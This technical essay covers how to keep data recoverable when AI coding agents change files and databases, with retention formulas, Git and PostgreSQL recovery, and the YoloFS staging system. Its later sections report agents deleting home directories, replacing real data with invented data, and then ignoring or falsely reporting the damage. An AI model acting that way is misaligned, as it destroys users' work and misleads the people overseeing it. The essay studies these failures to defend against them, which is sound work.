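Before an administrator can draw a graph like the one for `budget.xlsx`, she has to decide what counts as a state. She can build a working definition from known parts, though the combination is not a published theorem. The home state, the return policy and the probability δ come from Moldovan and Abbeel, the limits on loss and delay come from backup practice, and the expiry dates come from the storage system's settings.

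### What belongs to the state

For stored data, the state has four parts:

x = (V, C, P, t)

V is the live data, meaning the files or tables that people and programs use. C lists the copies, with a content date and an expiry for each. A copy holds the data as it stood at its content date, and the system destroys the copy at its expiry. P records who may use each copy, and t is the current time.

The data in a copy can date from well before the copy is finished. Hewlett Packard's *Method of estimating storage system reliability*, a patent on predicting data loss, gives the example of a weekly tape backup that starts at midnight on Saturday and ends at midnight on Monday, but holds Saturday's data.

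*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) also defines the state to include stored copies. The state includes the versions of each file, the agent's memory, its history, its saved checkpoints and the records of which versions passed a check. These parts are allowed to disagree, so the agent's memory may describe an older version of a file than the one on disk.

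Such disagreement matters most when someone rewinds the agent. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its context (the conversation and results it has accumulated) and the state of the world. The harness can always roll back the context by cutting the transcript short, but it can only partly roll back the world. If it cuts the transcript to a point before `rm notes.txt`, the notes stay deleted, but the model reads a transcript in which they still exist. The agent may also repeat a step. Zhang and Liu warn that retrying a call can duplicate the operation if the first attempt went through. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects so that it can restrict what a restored agent retries.

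Rolling back the context can lose data. If the agent read `notes.txt` before deleting it, the transcript may contain the only remaining copy of its text. The transcript then belongs in C like any other copy, and somebody should save it before the harness rolls back the context.

Two states can have identical live data but differ in safety. Suppose `prices.csv` contains a wrong price, one good copy exists, and reading that copy takes four hours. The owner needs the right price by 18:00 today, and the administrator will restore the file.

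| State | Good copy expires | May the administrator read it? | Clock | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Midnight tonight | Yes | 09:00 | Yes, by 13:00 |
| B | 11:00 today | Yes | 09:00 | No, the copy expires during the read |
| C | Midnight tonight | No | 09:00 | No, she has no access |
| D | Midnight tonight | Yes | 15:00 | No, the read ends at 19:00 |

B, C and D each differ from A in one part of the state, but all four have the same live data. A becomes D if nobody acts for six hours. Zhai and colleagues leave elapsed time out of their state because it doesn't affect their rollback decisions, but for stored data it can determine whether a restore is possible.

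### The definition

Let V(s) be the live data as it stood at time s. The home state is V(h), the data at a chosen time h. A state x is recoverable for a party p if p has a restore procedure q, which p can carry out from x with the rights and knowledge p has, such that

Pr[ q makes the live data match V(s) by time T, for some s from h − λ to h ] ≥ δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Example for `prices.csv` |
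|---|---|---|
| h | The home time | Monday 09:00, when the agent's session starts |
| λ | The most good work the owner will give up | 24 hours |
| match | The level of exactness | Byte for byte |
| T | The deadline | Tuesday 18:00 |
| p | The party who restores | The administrator |
| q | The restore procedure | Copy the file back from the nightly backup |
| δ | The lowest acceptable probability | 0.95 |

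δ has the same role as in Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety, but it applies to one state instead of a whole policy. If λ is 0, δ is 1, there is no deadline and p may take any action, the condition becomes the definition of reversibility that *POLAR* cites from classical planning. The extra parameters are needed because backups are out of date, slow to restore and sometimes broken.

The formula does not specify when the restore begins. If it begins immediately, the test depends on the copies that exist now. But people restore a file only after noticing that it is wrong, and some copies may have expired by then. Noticing the error corresponds to the recall in Moldovan and Abbeel's formula. An owner who leaves an agent unattended therefore needs the condition to hold when they notice the error, and has to set the deadline accordingly.

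### Which earlier state

The start of the session is the easiest home state to identify, because the harness has the start time and can copy the data just before it. But a full restore also erases the agent's good work from that session, even if only the last command went wrong.

Restoring the data to the moment just before the error would save that work, but nobody knows in advance when the error will come, so the owner would need frequent copies or a change log. Hewlett Packard makes the same distinction for storage failures. After a disk array fails, the target is as close to the present as possible, while after a deletion or corruption it is just before the error, which may be far in the past. A fault that spreads slowly damages different files at different times, so recovery may need more than one target. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects its users' data,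 notes that engineers may have to restore each affected item to its own point in time.

A third candidate is the latest version that someone has checked. Zhang and Liu describe an agent that saves an approved document as checkpoint A and an exploratory edit as checkpoint B. B fails a required check, and then a tool call fails. Restoring the newest checkpoint brings back B, which is the wrong choice. Confirming that the restore was exact would not reveal the mistake, and neither would checking the final document, because the agent may have repaired B by then. Zhang and Liu reproduced this in small file tests with checks and policies they supplied themselves, which shows that the mistake can happen but not how often. A checked version has the best claim to be good, but its approval can become outdated, since a price list that a manager approved in March may be wrong by June.

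For most sessions, the starting state is a sensible minimum to guarantee. The owner can aim for a later state when the copies allow it.

### Bytes, rows or meaning

Byte equality suits ordinary files, and a program can check it by comparing checksums. It is usually too strict for a database, because a reloaded table can contain the same rows in a different physical layout. Waghmare and Sufi therefore compared a SQLite database's rows and table definitions rather than its file layout.

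For Git, the comparison covered the latest commit on the branch, the staging area (changes waiting to go into the next commit), the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. It left out timestamps and Git's internal log of past positions. In one test, a commit was made in the middle of a merge and then undone with the documented command. The branch, the staging area and the files came back, but the merge markers didn't. Comparing only the files would have counted this as a full restoration.

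Comparing rows can miss inconsistencies between two data stores. Google describes applications that keep large files in one system and the records about them in another, with independent backups. Engineers can restore both systems exactly and still end up with records that point to missing files, because the backups come from different moments. A test of what the data means would require every record to have its file and every order to have its customer. Someone has to write these conditions down, and they work best alongside a row comparison. They aren't enough on their own, because an empty database satisfies both.

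The tolerance in the definition is better stated in hours of lost work than as a percentage of correct bytes. Google points out that even if 99.99 percent of the bytes in a 2 GB file are correct, up to 200 KB are garbled, which in most cases makes a program or database unusable.

### Who restores

Waghmare and Sufi judge recovery relative to a named "principal" and count only the authority and recovery tools that the principal already has. Both the authority and the tools belong in P, so the owner has to choose whom to name as the principal.

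The agent can restore data fastest, within the same session, but it has to notice its mistake first, and the rights that let it use a backup may also let it damage the backup. The user is slower but more likely to know which price was correct. A storage provider may hold copies that neither of them can touch, but it must verify who is asking, and its staff may not answer before the deadline. For unattended work, a human administrator with separate credentials is the safest choice to restore the data. If the agent can also undo its own mistakes, that saves time, but the claim that the data is recoverable doesn't depend on it.

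Users can lose access to data even if every copy survives. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that an attacker who disables all of a customer's accounts has no need to delete the backups. Deleting the encryption key has the same effect. An agent told to remove unused accounts or old keys could do either by accident. The NCSC recommends agreeing on a separate means of access that works when the organisation's own systems are down, such as a passphrase kept on paper that the provider checks by phone. P should therefore list working accounts and keys as well as formal permissions.

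### How much loss and how much delay

Backup practice already has names for the limits on data loss and delay. The US standards agency NIST defines the recovery point objective as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data from its most recent backup. This point depends on how much data loss the business can tolerate. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. It must fit within the maximum tolerable downtime, which is the longest interruption to the whole business process that the owner will accept.

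*Designing for disasters* (Keeton, Santos and colleagues, 2004) defines the recovery point objective as the longest period of recent updates that the owner can accept losing. This is λ in the definition when home is the moment of the failure. The recovery time objective corresponds to the time between the failure and T. *A framework for evaluating storage system dependability* contains models for estimating data loss and recovery time in systems that combine methods such as backup and mirroring.

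Keeton and colleagues also explain how to choose the limits, which should state a goal ("lose no more than 24 hours' updates") rather than a method ("back up once a day"). They prefer to go further and give the cost of each hour of lost updates and each hour of outage, so that a program can weigh these costs against the price of better storage. If each lost hour of orders costs a firm $500, a single failure with nightly copies can cost $12,000 in lost orders, which the firm can compare with the price of hourly copies. Family photographs or a half-written book are harder to price, so private users may have to choose λ directly.

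The largest possible loss can exceed the interval between copies. Keeton and colleagues model a mirror that sends its updates in batches, and put its worst-case loss at two intervals, or two hours of work for an hourly mirror, because one batch may be in transit while the next is still being collected.

Restoring data too late can be almost as bad as losing it. Google describes an email provider that had a long outage and told users their mail was gone, then announced several days later that it could recover the data. By then, users had been working with temporary accounts, and some had set up new ones. For its own office applications, Google suggests 24 hours as a starting point for when data has been unavailable too long. In the formula, a restore that finishes after T counts as a failure even if every byte is correct.

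The usual recovery objectives don't account for the delay before someone notices an agent's mistake. NIST's definition relies on the most recent backup, which is reasonable after a fire or a disk failure because people notice those immediately. But a wrong price can sit in a file for a week while the backup program copies it every night, so the most recent backup contains the error too. A firm can therefore meet a 24-hour recovery point objective and still have no good copy to restore. Keeton and colleagues treat corruption as equivalent to losing the main copy, which keeps their model simple but leaves out this delay.

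### Losing safety by waiting

State A became state D without a command from anyone, which can happen only in a world with a clock. Turchetta and colleagues require a safe set of states from which the agent can start, and point out that a single state is enough if some action leads back to it, so that the agent can stay there indefinitely. Once the clock is part of the state, no action leads back to the same state, because t changes even when the agent waits.

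Suppose Monday's price list is the fixed home state. While the live file still matches it, there is nothing to restore, and waiting does no harm unless something else changes the file. Once the live file is wrong and every good copy has an expiry date, waiting long enough always leads out of the safe set, so these damaged states can't belong to an invariant set unless somebody restores the file or keeps a good copy from expiring. The nightly backup job doesn't help, because tonight's copy will contain the wrong price.

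One remedy is to shrink the safe set and add a mechanism that keeps the system inside it. Suppose the administrator needs up to 24 hours to respond to an alarm and 4 hours to read a copy. A damaged state then counts as safe only if a good copy has at least 28 hours left before it expires. A program watches the expiry dates and raises the alarm before the remaining time falls below that margin, and the administrator either restores the file or extends the life of the copy. The margin protects against expiry only if someone responds, so the set is invariant for the storage, the alarm and the administrator together. The program also can't determine which copies are good, so if nobody has found the error, it has to protect the last checked version.

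The other remedy is to let the home state change over time. Once the owner has checked and accepted Monday's changes, Tuesday's data becomes the home state and the copy of Monday's data may expire. Each home state then needs to remain recoverable only until the next check is complete. If the person who does the checks goes on holiday, the home state stays the same and its copy has to last longer.

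A claim of recoverability should therefore come with an end date, such as "recoverable until Friday at noon". When an action is treated as restorable because a copy was saved, Waghmare and Sufi require the deployment to declare which state it saves, how to restore it and how long it keeps the copy. They didn't test what happens when that period ends, so their restoration results apply only while the copy exists.

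Soft delete needs the same end date. NCSC points out in its cloud principles that the protection fails if an attacker soft-deletes every backup and the owner doesn't notice until the waiting period is over. An agent can cause the same problem by emptying the wrong backup folder.

### How long to keep a copy

The minimum retention window follows from a short calculation. Suppose the agent makes an error at time e, when the last good copy is a hours old. If the system keeps each copy for R hours from its content date, it destroys this one at e − a + R. Someone discovers the error after the detection delay D and needs L hours to read the copy, so the read ends at e + D + L. The copy lasts long enough if

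e + D + L ≤ e − a + R

Adding a to both sides and subtracting e gives the retention rule:

R ≥ a + D + L

Suppose a system copies `prices.csv` every midnight and keeps each copy for 168 hours, which is seven days. The owner checks the prices every Monday at noon. One Monday, just after the check, the agent writes a wrong price. The last good copy is from midnight, so a = 12. The next check is a week later, so D = 168. With L = 4, the rule requires

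12 + 168 + 4 = 184 hours

Recovery fails because the system keeps copies for only 168 hours. The good copy expired at midnight, 12 hours before the owner looked and 16 hours before the administrator could have read it.

When the owner opens the backup folder that Monday, she finds seven copies, dated from Tuesday to Monday. The system made all of them after the error, so each contains the wrong price. The backup program ran correctly every night, but in doing so it replaced the good copies with bad ones. Seven copies protect against a damaged disk or an unreadable file, provided that one failure can't destroy them all, but not against an error older than the oldest copy.

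The error could also have happened just before midnight, when the last good copy was almost 24 hours old. With the same delay of 168 hours, the requirement rises to 24 + 168 + 4 = 196 hours. An administrator who doesn't know when an error will happen should use this worst case.

| Copies | Delay until discovery | Worst-case requirement | Is 168 hours enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 168 hours | 24 + 168 + 4 = 196 | No |
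| Hourly | 168 hours | 1 + 168 + 4 = 173 | No |
| Nightly | 120 hours | 24 + 120 + 4 = 148 | Yes |
| Nightly | 24 hours | 24 + 24 + 4 = 52 | Yes |

More frequent copies reduce how much good work a restore loses, but they do little to help recover from an error that stays hidden for a week. R has to exceed D + L however often the system copies the data. In this example, checking the file every five days solves the problem without extra storage.

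Hewlett Packard's patent contains a close precursor of the retention rule. For a system that keeps N copies made at intervals of c hours, it gives the retention period as (N − 1) × c. For seven nightly copies, this is 6 × 24 = 144 hours. The retention rule gives the same number, since a window of 168 hours minus a worst-case age of 24 leaves 144 for discovery and reading. The patent also adds the time it takes to send and write a copy, which is zero here. Under the patent's method, no copy can serve for the recovery if the oldest available one is later than the target time. The analyst supplies that target time, whereas the retention rule derives it from the detection delay.

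The reading time L is easy to underestimate. For recovery from a remote mirror, Keeton and colleagues divide the amount of data by the speed of the connection. Their example workload is 1.36 TB, and one of the connections they consider carries 6 MiB per second. Over a single such connection, the copy would take about 60 hours, and the worst case for the weekly check would rise to 252 hours. If the administrator can suspend expiry as soon as she discovers an error, the retention window needs to cover only the time until she discovers it, but the full reading time still counts towards the deadline T.

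### Choosing the detection delay

D is the least certain number in the rule, because nobody can measure the delay for an error that nobody has found. Google studied 19 of its data recoveries and found that the hardest involved minor corruption or deletion that engineers discovered weeks to months after releasing the faulty software. Nineteen cases from one company can't establish a typical delay, and they were caused by software bugs rather than AI agents, but they show that a week of backups can be far too little. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, most users noticed the harm immediately. However, people rarely report damage they haven't noticed, so the sample probably contains too few long delays.

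The probability δ accounts for this uncertainty. With nightly copies, a 168-hour window and a 4-hour read, the system can always tolerate a delay of up to 168 − 24 − 4 = 140 hours in noticing an error. Suppose the owner estimates that 97 percent of errors are noticed within that time, and that 98 percent of restores then succeed. If the restores finish before the deadline and lose no more work than the owner allows, the probability of recovery is at least 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95, which just meets the requirement in the example. If only 90 percent of errors were noticed in time, the guaranteed probability would fall to 0.88, and better backup hardware couldn't raise it above 0.90.

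An owner who expects long delays can keep a few old copies instead of every nightly one. NCSC gives the example of keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year. If someone discovers an error after 40 days, the daily copies from before the error have expired, but a monthly one still exists. That copy may be a month older than the error, so restoring it can lose up to a month of good changes. Late discovery increases a as well as D, and the copy passes the test only if λ is large enough to allow the larger a.

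The window also has to be a period of time rather than a number of copies. A system that keeps the last seven copies and makes one each night covers a week. But if the harness also makes a copy after every agent session, seven short sessions in an afternoon replace the whole set, and R falls from 168 hours to a few. NCSC recommends storing backups for a fixed period because an attacker could otherwise push out the good copies with a quick series of corrupted ones, and a busy agent can also push them out through normal work.

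Keeping everything forever would satisfy the rule, but storage costs money and privacy limits how long data can be kept. Google's principle is that a service must destroy data within a reasonable time after its users delete it, and backups that still contain the data delay this. Suppose a firm has promised to erase deleted customer records from every copy within 30 days, or 720 hours. With nightly copies and a 4-hour read, it can count on recovering from errors that it discovers within 692 hours, just under 29 days. While that promise stands, more storage won't help with an error that goes unnoticed for two months, so the firm has to check its data more often.

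## Finding the ways back for files

The retention rule starts from a list of copies, but for ordinary files nobody keeps that list in one place. Sebastien Guillemot, a software developer, had to put his together after his agent deleted his home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how the agent was testing a clean-up script that had to recognise dangerous targets. The script correctly flagged the home directory, but the test's own clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot had no daily backup, but he got most of the data back from Git, session logs and Nix, a package manager that can rebuild installed software from a configuration file.

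An administrator who makes the same search before the agent starts can still create whatever copy turns out to be missing.

### Taking stock before a change

The search begins with Git, continues with other copies on the same disk, and ends with copies elsewhere.

| Where to look | What it preserves | What it omits | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed version | The file as of each commit | Edits since the last commit | Not while a branch or tag leads to the commit |
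| Uncommitted change | The current text, and any version added with `git add` | Drafts that came and went between commits | At the next overwrite, except for added versions |
| Untracked file | The current text only | All history | At the next overwrite or deletion |
| Trash | The file as it stood when someone moved it there | Files deleted with `rm`, and overwritten versions | When someone empties it, or at an age or size limit |
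| Synced-folder history | The versions that reached the server | Other folders, and edits between uploads | At a limit set by the service and the type of account |
| Filesystem snapshot | Everything in the covered area at one moment | Later changes, and paths outside that area | When a schedule or a person deletes it |
| Separate backup | The selected files as of the last run | Excluded paths, and changes since that run | At the end of its retention window |

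The command `git status --short --ignored` tells the first three rows apart. It marks a changed file with `M`, an untracked one with `??` and an ignored one with `!!`. Ignored files are those the project's `.gitignore` list keeps out of version control, and Zhong and colleagues note that these are often the sensitive ones. A tracked file that doesn't appear in the output matches its last commit.

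For the remaining rows, the administrator should look for the file itself, because a service can be switched on without holding a copy of it. The administrator can open the version history on the sync service's website, browse the latest snapshot, and find the path in the backup's file list. A sync service is a way back only if it stores earlier versions, since the sync program copies a deletion or a bad edit to every device, often within seconds. The limits in the last column depend on product settings and subscriptions, so the administrator has to look them up for the account in question.

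Each copy then gets a content date and an expiry in the list C. Suppose `notes.txt` is untracked and outside any synced folder, but the filesystem takes a snapshot every hour and keeps each one for 24 hours. Copying one small file out of a snapshot takes almost no time, so L is close to zero and the rule R ≥ a + D + L becomes 24 ≥ 1 + D. Someone therefore has to notice the damage within 23 hours. If that is too short, or if the search finds no copy, the harness should capture the file before the agent changes it.

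### What happens on disk

A filesystem stores a file's name separately from its contents, which occupy fixed-size units of the disk called blocks. When an agent runs `rm notes.txt`, the filesystem removes the name. If the file has no other name and no running program has it open, the filesystem also marks its blocks as free. The old bytes stay on the disk until new data overwrites them.

Truncation cuts a file short but keeps its name. The shell command `> notes.txt` sets the length to zero and frees the file's blocks, as a deletion would. Overwriting in place instead puts the new bytes in the same blocks, so the old bytes are gone once the write reaches the disk. Many editors avoid this by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. This frees the old blocks, but their contents stay on the disk for a while.

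Undelete programs search free blocks for the contents of deleted files. On a mechanical disk they can succeed if nothing has reused the space, but an agent that keeps downloading packages and building software may overwrite that space within minutes. Anyone who wants to try should first stop the agent and all other writing to the disk. Even then, the program may find only fragments, or whole files without their names.

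Undeletion usually recovers less from a solid-state drive. The drive has to erase flash memory before rewriting it, and it works faster if it erases in advance, so the operating system uses a command called TRIM to tell it which blocks are free. After that, many drives return zeros for those blocks even if they haven't yet erased the memory. Some systems send TRIM right after a deletion, and others send it in batches, once a week on many Linux machines. A file deleted just after a weekly batch may survive for some days, but nobody can usefully estimate the probability of that in advance, so undeletion shouldn't count towards δ.

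Some filesystems, including Btrfs and ZFS, normally use copy-on-write. They put changed data into free blocks and then point the file to the new location, so the write doesn't destroy the old version. The filesystem then frees the old blocks and may reuse or trim them, unless a snapshot keeps them in use. Because a snapshot keeps old blocks instead of copying files, it takes up hardly any space at first and grows as the live files change.

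### When an overwrite is worse than a deletion

Moving a file to the trash does little more than rename it. The filesystem keeps all the file's blocks, so the user can drag it back. Overwriting a file does not put the old version in the trash. If a user asks for a summary of `notes.txt` and the agent saves the summary under that name, the original text is lost, with no copy in the trash.

An overwrite also tends to have a longer detection delay D than a deletion. Someone looking in the folder can see that a file is missing, but the new `notes.txt` looks normal until they open it.

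Among the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, 44 percent were writes, 39 percent were deletions, and the rest were leaked secrets. In the harmful writes, agents replaced source code with placeholder text, cut files to zero bytes, or replaced real data with invented data. Deletions are also serious because `rm` bypasses the trash. A harness can offer a tool that moves files to the trash instead, but a program the agent starts may still delete them directly.

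### What Git keeps after a hard reset

`git reset --hard` moves a branch to a chosen commit and makes the tracked files match it. According to Git's documentation, the command discards changes to tracked files and deletes untracked files that are in the way of tracked ones. Whether the lost text can be recovered depends on whether Git ever stored it as an object.

Git stores the contents of a file as a blob, a directory listing as a tree, and a version of the whole project as a commit. A commit points to its tree and usually to the commit before it. A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work. An object is reachable if Git can get to it by following these pointers.

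Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* works through a loss of this kind. A repository has five commits, and a hard reset moves its main branch back to the third. The last two disappear from the project log because no branch leads to them, but their objects are still on the disk. Git's reflog records every commit that the user's current position (HEAD) has pointed to. The command `git reflog` lists the last commit as `ab1afef`, and `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` creates a branch at that commit. Since it points to the commit before it, both are recovered.

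The example then removes the new branch and the reflog. Nothing leads to the two commits any more, but `git fsck --full`, which checks the whole object store, still reports `ab1afef` as a "dangling commit". Creating a branch at that commit recovers it a second time.

These ways back expire when Git cleans up. The manual for version 2.55, which Git dates to June 2026, gives three default periods:

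- Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days.
- It keeps them for only 30 days if their commits are unreachable from the branch's current tip.
- It keeps unreachable objects until they are two weeks old.

Commits abandoned in a hard reset normally fall under Git's 30-day reflog limit, so an administrator who remembers only the 90-day limit will overestimate how long they can be recovered. The two-week grace period for unreachable objects doesn't necessarily add time, because Git counts it from the object's modification time. An old object can therefore disappear in the first clean-up after its last reflog entry expires.

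In practice the objects may last much longer, because automatic clean-up starts only when the repository has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs, the files in which Git bundles objects. But each setting also accepts the value `now`, which removes the waiting period. Git's instructions for permanently removing a large file include deleting the reflog directory, `.git/logs`, and end with `git prune --expire now`. An agent that follows these instructions to shrink a repository also destroys the commits that a user might have wanted back.

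Work that the user added but never committed has weaker protection. CodeRefinery's *Undoing and recovering*, a lesson for researchers who write software, teaches that people can almost always get back anything they have committed "or at least" added, which goes further than Git's own warning about uncommitted work. Added work can be recovered because `git add` already stores a blob, which `git fsck` can find. But a blob contains no file name and no reflog entry leads to it, so the user may have to open dozens of blobs to find the right one before the two weeks are up.

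A message in the mailing-list thread *Git reset --hard with staged changes* describes how a hard reset leaves a new, untracked file in place but deletes it from the folder if the user has added it to Git. Adding the file therefore stores a copy but also exposes the one in the folder to deletion.

| Work before the hard reset | In the folder afterwards | What Git still holds | Default protection |
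|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, then abandoned | The older version | Commit, tree and blob | Reflog entry for 30 days |
| Added, not committed | The committed version, or no file | A nameless blob | Until the blob is two weeks old |
| Edited, not added | The committed version | Nothing of the edit | None |
| New file, not added | Usually still there | Nothing | None |

The edits in the third row have no protection because saving a file in an editor doesn't involve Git. The text exists only in the folder, and the reset overwrites it. A harness can protect such edits by making a commit on a separate branch before each session. The commit has to include untracked files, and the harness needs another place to store files that should never enter the project's history.

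### What the 290 reports contain

Even a careful routine with Git covers only the repository. In a study by Zhong and colleagues (SOSP 2026), 42 percent of the harmful cases involved damage outside the project directory, including damage to system files, other user files and secrets. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell also reads `~` as that directory. An inventory of only the files the agent meant to change would have included none of the files it destroyed.

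The researchers gathered the 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, excluding cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. They cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The researchers measured impact only for incidents and attacks whose reports gave the relevant detail.

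| Recovery, where known | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 23% | Personal data without a backup |
| Partial loss | 17% | Work not yet committed to Git |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% | Restoring from backups |
| Easy to recover | 31% | `git checkout` |

The first two rows make up the 40 percent that nobody could fully recover. These shares describe what people chose to report in public. Someone who fixes a small mistake with one Git command has little reason to write about it, so easy recoveries are probably more common in daily use than in the table. The study also can't show how likely an agent is to lose a file, because nobody counted the sessions where nothing went wrong. The researchers sorted 100 of the reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

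The agents were poor at noticing damage they had caused. In cases where the report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened 68 percent of the time, apologised 21 percent of the time and gave a false account 11 percent of the time. A recovery plan that relies on the agent to report the damage will therefore often fail.

Zhong and colleagues found that the model failed in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and user approval in 105, with many reports counted more than once. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. The researchers concluded that protection belongs in the filesystem, where a program can observe what a command did to the files regardless of the command's wording.

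### Holding changes back until the user agrees

Their system, YoloFS, is a layer between the agent and the ordinary filesystem, which they call the base. The agent sees its changes take effect as usual, but the base stays as it was until the user commits them. (A commit in YoloFS is separate from a commit in Git.) This is staging, and it works with three structures:

- The file store holds the contents of new and changed files.
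- The override tree tells YoloFS, for each changed path, whether to use a file from the store, a file from the base, or none.
- The journal lists every change to the tree in order.

Suppose the agent changes a price in `prices.csv` and deletes `notes.txt`. When the agent opens `prices.csv` for writing, YoloFS copies the file into the store and sends the agent's writes to the copy. When the agent deletes `notes.txt`, YoloFS records in the tree that the file is absent and leaves the original untouched. If the agent renames a 10 GB video, YoloFS only changes which path points to it. OverlayFS, a Linux system for layering changes over a base, copies all 10 GB by default.

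At the end of the session, the user sees a list of added, changed, deleted and renamed files, and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent cannot commit or discard them. Discarding the changes restores all files, including untracked files and those outside the project, exactly as they were at the start of the session, because the base never changed. The journal and the stored files survive a crash.

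Staging protects files only until the user commits the changes, which applies the agent's deletions and replacements to the base. After that, the user depends on Git, snapshots and backups again. The user therefore controls how long the original files are retained, but staging helps only if the user notices the damage during the review. It also doesn't protect against changes the agent makes elsewhere, such as in a remote database.

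By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command, so that one bad command doesn't force the user to throw away a whole session of good work. It does this by adding a marker to the journal. If the next command changes a file that is already in the store, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the earlier one. The agent can then "travel" to a marker, and YoloFS rebuilds the override tree as it stood at that point. Unlike a ZFS rollback, which discards everything after the chosen snapshot, traveling keeps the abandoned changes, so an agent that went back by mistake can return, and the user can see what went wrong.

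Reading a private key can't be undone in this way. For such cases, YoloFS asks the user about a path when a command first tries to use it, and the user can turn the answer into a lasting rule.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To find out whether agents would use these tools, Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines. In each, the agent had to run a routine command that also did something destructive. For example, a formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the project's source code. In some projects the destructive code was in a readable script, and in others it was in a compiled program without source code. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent which files had changed. The researchers gave the agent no extra instruction to look for damage.

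| Agent | Undid the damage | Left it staged for the user | Asked the user first | Damaged the files | Failed to run the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex asked each time because its sandbox, which restricts the files a command can use, had stopped the command. Its question showed the command but not the hidden damage, so the researchers didn't count these cases as successes.

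In the eight successful runs, the list of changes was enough to make Claude suspicious. When a code checker deleted two files, Claude judged that unusual for such a tool and went back. In the three runs it missed, the changes looked like part of the job, and Claude accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, an installer overwrote two configuration files, and a repair tool reset others. One of the overwritten files was `.env`, which usually holds passwords and is commonly kept out of Git. On an ordinary filesystem, a user without another copy would therefore have lost the old settings.

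Staging prevented lasting damage in all 11 tasks because of its design, regardless of what the agent noticed. The figure of eight out of 11 is less certain. The researchers designed their own tasks and kept the projects small so that unexpected changes would be easy to spot, whereas a real build can change thousands of files. They also did not test whether people reviewing the other three cases would have rejected the changes, and a tired user could accept a plausible deletion as Claude did.

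### The cost in routine work

The second test measured interruptions, because people switch off protection that interrupts them too often. It had 112 tasks, each with a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting. The paths were inside the project, outside it, or behind a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
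|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Claude Code needed fewer than half as many user decisions with YoloFS as without it, and completed about as many tasks. Codex did equally well on both measures, but it lets commands write to the project without staging the changes first. A program stood in for the user and answered every question with "allow" and, where it could, "don't ask again". The test therefore measured how often YoloFS would interrupt people, but not whether they would answer wisely.

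YoloFS added little overhead. It read and wrote a 1 GB staged file at within 2 percent of the speed of Ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem underneath it. In a longer trial with the Linux kernel source code, YoloFS matched Ext4 except for 3.5 seconds at the end, when it committed more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS couldn't go beyond about 50 snapshots in these tests. YoloFS runs only on Linux kernels 6.8 and 7.0, so Windows and macOS users still have to rely on the copies in their inventory.

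## Finding the ways back for databases

File staging doesn't cover a remote database, but most databases keep some history. An administrator can use it to undo a mistake until a clean-up removes it. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, keeps several kinds of history, which disappear at different times.

### One wrong DELETE

Suppose a shop keeps 40,000 orders in an `orders` table, and a user asks an agent to remove the test orders. The agent runs `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id < 1000`, assuming that only test accounts have low IDs. The command removes 9,000 rows, most of them real orders from the shop's oldest customers.

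If the agent typed `BEGIN` first, it opened a transaction, a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. Until it commits, other users still see all 40,000 orders, and `ROLLBACK` cancels the deletion. `COMMIT` makes the deletion final, and `ROLLBACK` can no longer undo it. Many programs, including PostgreSQL's command-line client, commit every command automatically unless the user opens a transaction. An agent that sends the `DELETE` without `BEGIN` therefore loses the chance to roll back as soon as the command finishes.

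The deleted rows are still on the disk after the commit. According to PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming*, neither `UPDATE` nor `DELETE` removes the old version of a row immediately, because other transactions may still need to see it. If a colleague started a report before the deletion and it uses a fixed view of the data, her session can still read all 40,000 orders, and she could copy them out. Ordinary new queries skip the deleted rows, so the administrator would need an add-on such as pg_dirtyread to see them.

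A clean-up process called vacuuming later frees the space for new rows. By default, PostgreSQL vacuums a table automatically once its dead rows exceed 50 plus 20 percent of the table's rows, which is 8,050 here. The 9,000 deleted orders are over that limit, so vacuuming will probably start within minutes. If the agent had deleted only 500, they might have stayed on the disk for weeks. Dead rows are therefore an unreliable way to recover data, especially after a large deletion.

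Once the rows are gone, the administrator has to rebuild the database from a full backup and the log of later changes. After the retention period for the backup and log ends, the administrator can recover rows only from an older export or snapshot.

| Stage | What has just closed | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction still open | Nothing | `ROLLBACK` |
| After the commit | `ROLLBACK` | Dead rows for a short time, and the full copy with its log |
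| After vacuuming | Dead rows | The full copy with its log |
| After the logs expire | Return to a chosen moment | An older export or snapshot, if one exists |

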